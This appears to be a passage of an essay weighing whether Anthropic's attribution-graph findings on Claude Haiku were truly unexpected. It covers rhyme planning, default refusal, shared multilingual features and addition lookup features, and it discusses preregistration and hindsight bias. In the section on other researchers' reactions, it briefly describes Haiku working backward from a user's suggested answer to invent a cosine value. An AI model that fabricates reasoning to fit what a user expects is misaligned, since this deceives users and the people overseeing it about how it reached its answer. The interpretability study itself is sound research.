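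He also writes that the planning result went against a view, held "in at least some quarters", that language models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. People who hold that view may be astonished that a chatbot plans a rhyme in advance, but their surprise is weak evidence that the researchers were surprised. Interpretability researchers already had evidence of look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks.

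Perrigo agrees with the team that the finding on languages isn't entirely new. He says researchers had conjectured for years that models work in a space outside any particular language, and that earlier interpretability work supported this. Chris Olah, an Anthropic cofounder who led the research, told him that the paper contributed the most detailed account so far of how this happens inside a model.

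Perrigo's article reverses the order of the research when it says that the researchers identified what the rhyme feature was for by suppressing it and watching the model end its line with "jaguar". Lindsey and colleagues say that they chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of suppression. If Perrigo's order were right, the experiment could not have tested the label, because the label would have been based on its result.

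In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researcher Joshua Batson says that because of how developers train these systems, "we haven't understood how those capabilities actually emerged". This explains why a finding could surprise researchers, but it isn't an example of one that did.

### Surprising in outline, or only in the details

Under the heading "Unexpected Discoveries", Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why a result might be hard to anticipate. Sometimes the mechanism itself was unexpected. In other cases, the outline was not too surprising, but a researcher would still have had to guess specific details to form a complete, testable hypothesis.

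The planned rhyme and the default refusal surprised the authors, while they expected the multilingual result. "Languages share features" was a familiar idea in 2025, but testing it by switching off part of the model requires knowing which part. The testable version is that one group of antonym features is active on the last token, another group represents the size of "small", and replacing either changes the answer in all three languages. One stranger detail is that English quotation marks favour English words mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress those words. Someone who correctly guessed that English was the default would probably have expected a simple push toward English.

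The authors don't count a detail as hard to guess if a computer can try every possibility. Their examples are the token and the layer where a computation happens.

This exclusion applies to one of the best-known parts of the rhyme result, its location on the line break. Researchers could find that location by copying the model's state at every token and layer, but they would first have to suspect that the model chooses its rhyme early. Other details are harder to enumerate, such as "rabbit" and "habit" being active together. The link from "rabbit" to the comparison features that lead Haiku to write "like a" is harder still, and probably wouldn't be on any list of hypotheses about rhyme.

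The addition findings also include a detail that few people would think to look for. A researcher could reasonably propose that a model stores a table of single-digit sums, but would be much less likely to test whether the entry for 6 and 9 helps predict when an astronomical measurement ends, or the year of a citation.

However, the graphs were only partly responsible for that discovery. The researchers noticed the reuse while reading the passages of text on which the lookup feature is most active, and then built a graph for the citation. Researchers can also get such passages from sparse autoencoders and single-layer transcoders. The graph and the interventions were needed to show how the feature contributes to the year.

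### Is finding the hypothesis harder than testing it?

The distinction between outline and detail supports a broader argument about method. Lindsey and colleagues contrast their method with "guess and probe", in which researchers start with a hypothesis about what a model does and then check it, for example with a linear probe. They accept that simple tools may be enough once someone has the right hypothesis, but expect that finding it will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable and their behaviour more complex.

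They add that the difficulties of the two steps multiply. If it takes $n$ guesses to reach the right hypothesis and each guess costs $c$ to test, the total cost is

$$C = n \times c$$

A slow test therefore makes every wrong guess more expensive, and a hard question makes even a cheap test add up.

Most of the work with attribution graphs comes at the beginning, when researchers train the transcoder and build an interface for reading the graphs. After that, Lindsey and colleagues say, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. These times apply when the method works, which is on about a quarter of prompts. If failed prompts took as long as successful ones, each satisfying graph would take four to eight hours of reading on average. That is still short for a research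 project, but the average assumes that researchers can move on to another prompt when one fails, and a researcher with one particular question can't simply do that.

Later research on rhymes supports the claim that testing a hypothesis is easier than finding one. After the Haiku paper suggested that a model might store its planned rhyme at the line break, Maar et al. and Ma and Rui could look for the same thing in many open models using steering vectors, probes and copied states, without training a transcoder.

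In the same research, Ma and Rui also used guess and probe to find the five attention heads that carry Gemma's rhyme to the line break. A graph like Haiku's would have missed these heads. They didn't have to guess the heads, since a model has a limited number of them and researchers can test them. The hypothesis from the graph and the search through the heads worked well together, which fits Lindsey and colleagues' view that the two approaches are complementary.

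Researchers still have to guess when they use attribution graphs. The graph for Michael Batkin made it easier to guess that familiar names turn off the "can't answer" features, but someone had to make that guess and think of testing it with Michael Jordan. In the antonym study, someone had to think of swapping in synonym features.

The method also assumes that a model's activity can be described as a sum of sparse features, so researchers using it can be surprised only by mechanisms of that form. If the lookup features for 36+59 are fragments of a smoother computation, the team would have been surprised by the wrong mechanism, or not surprised when they should have been.

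Lindsey and colleagues expect hypothesis-driven methods to remain useful, especially with AI-assisted hypothesis generation and automated validation. This could weaken their argument. If a language model could propose five hundred mechanisms for a behaviour and test each one automatically, the number of guesses would matter much less, because each would take almost no effort. Graphs would keep their advantage only on mechanisms that neither people nor models think to propose. The link between "rabbit" and "like a" may be one of these, but the idea that Haiku plans its rhymes probably isn't, since Lindsey and colleagues present planning as the natural alternative to improvisation.

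### Would they have guessed?

Lindsey and colleagues ask whether their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed in advance. Their "subjective answer is yes", though they did not formally preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison.

To preregister their hypothesis, the team would have had to write down how they thought Haiku finds a rhyme, and how confident they were, before building the graph. In a blinded comparison, researchers who had not seen the graph could have proposed mechanisms for the same prompt, and judges could have scored the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

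One unexpected mechanism is enough to answer the literal question "yes", and the rhyme planning qualifies if the team's account of its expectations is accurate. But the argument for attribution graphs also depends on surprises being fairly common and on other methods being slow to find the same things.

We can't tell from the published cases how often the results surprised the authors. They say they highlight cases where they "managed to learn something interesting", and unexpected results are usually more interesting. The published cases would therefore lean toward surprises even if most of the graphs had confirmed what the authors already thought. The selection clearly wasn't strict, since the paper includes the multilingual study as further evidence for an old idea.

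Admitting a wrong guess is normally credible because it is a little embarrassing, but here the authors' admissions help the case for their method. Nothing suggests that the team is misreporting, and it credits earlier work freely and publishes results that went against its own graphs. The more ordinary problem is that even honest people have trouble remembering what they used to expect once they know how something turned out.

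Earlier papers are the nearest available substitute for a preregistration of what the team expected. By 2024, published work had already proposed that models add using heuristics, and that they combine rough size with exact remainders. It had also reported representations shared across languages, and features for known and unknown entities. Less had been published on the two findings the team calls surprising. Maar and colleagues describe the Haiku study as the first on implicit planning in poetry. Ferrando and colleagues had found the two kinds of entity feature, but not a default that one kind switches off. The earlier papers therefore fit fairly well with which results the team says it expected and which it says surprised it, and this is a reason to believe the team's account.

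Researchers outside Anthropic had already proposed three of the five findings in outline, so for those three the graphs added the detail and the connections between features.

### "I could have told you that"

Sceptics face the same problem with memory, because it is easy to claim afterwards that you guessed correctly. For example, once you know that the model declines to answer by default unless it recognises a name, you can build a good argument that it had to work this way. A model has hardly ever seen an unfamiliar name in training, so it can't learn to recognise each one. It would be simpler to learn to recognise familiar names and treat all others as unknown. That argument can easily make you feel that you would have predicted the finding.

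The argument should then apply to other models, but Nguyen and colleagues found almost the reverse in ten open models. Although they mostly used other kinds of question, the argument was probably written to fit the Haiku result, because it sounds convincing for Haiku but is little help in predicting how the other models behave.

Rhymes are a similar case. Copying the state at the line break clearly changed the rhyme in only one of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested, even though it may now seem obvious that a model has to prepare a rhyme before it starts the line. Someone reasoning only from Haiku and model size would have picked Llama 3 70B as a likely planner and been wrong, at least about the line break. This supports Lindsey and colleagues' expectation that mechanisms will be hard to predict. It also suggests that size and capability don't fully explain the difficulty, since it already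 appears between open models of similar ability.

Open tools now let anyone build an attribution graph, so researchers could fairly test how predictable such findings are. They could choose prompts at random, have several experts write down the mechanism they expect, and only then trace the graphs to see how often the experts were right. In a separate test, experts would try to pick out the real mechanism from a list that included plausible invented ones. If experts could recognize the right mechanism but rarely predict it, the findings would be hard to think of but unsurprising once stated, which is close to what the authors claim about details. The second test would also show how easily people accept a false mechanism as obvious.

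### How other researchers reacted

Anthropic also posted the announcement on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. One commenter there called two of the findings surprising and wanted to see them explored through other methods. The commenter thought one of them might mean that language models are less able than expected to reason about what they are about to say, although the research is best known for showing that a model plans ahead.

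Another reader pointed out that when Haiku works backward from a user's answer to make up a cosine value, it does something similar to choosing "rabbit" and then writing a line that leads to that word. Lindsey and colleagues make the same connection in their discussion section, where they write about working backward from a goal. If the two cases are related, they are not independent surprises, because a researcher who had seen the rhyme graph could reasonably have guessed the backward reasoning in the cosine case.

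A third commenter felt that the work came closer than earlier work to explaining a model's computations rather than cataloguing "cool-looking patterns" in its activity. The commenter also proposed an experiment and reasoned in advance about its result. In the citation example, Haiku had learned during training that adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding gives the year of publication. The proposed experiment would disguise sums in a way the model had never seen, so that it would have to infer from examples in the prompt that it should add.

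Information passes through a model's layers in one direction, so a model can't use an adder to check that addition fits the examples and then return to the same adder for the new numbers. If "add _9" becomes active only after the model has identified the task as addition, some other adder in earlier layers must have done the checking. The commenter concluded that a model must either contain several copies of the circuit or solve such problems in a qualitatively different way. A graph could show which, and might also predict how much less calculation a model can do when it first has to work out what kind of problem it has.

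This comment is closer to preregistration than anything in the two papers, because its reasoning was recorded before the result. Lindsey and colleagues make one similar prediction. They think Haiku may only be guessing what it knows based on familiar names, and conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for judging their own knowledge. Graphs of newer models on questions like the one about Karpathy's papers could show whether they were right.
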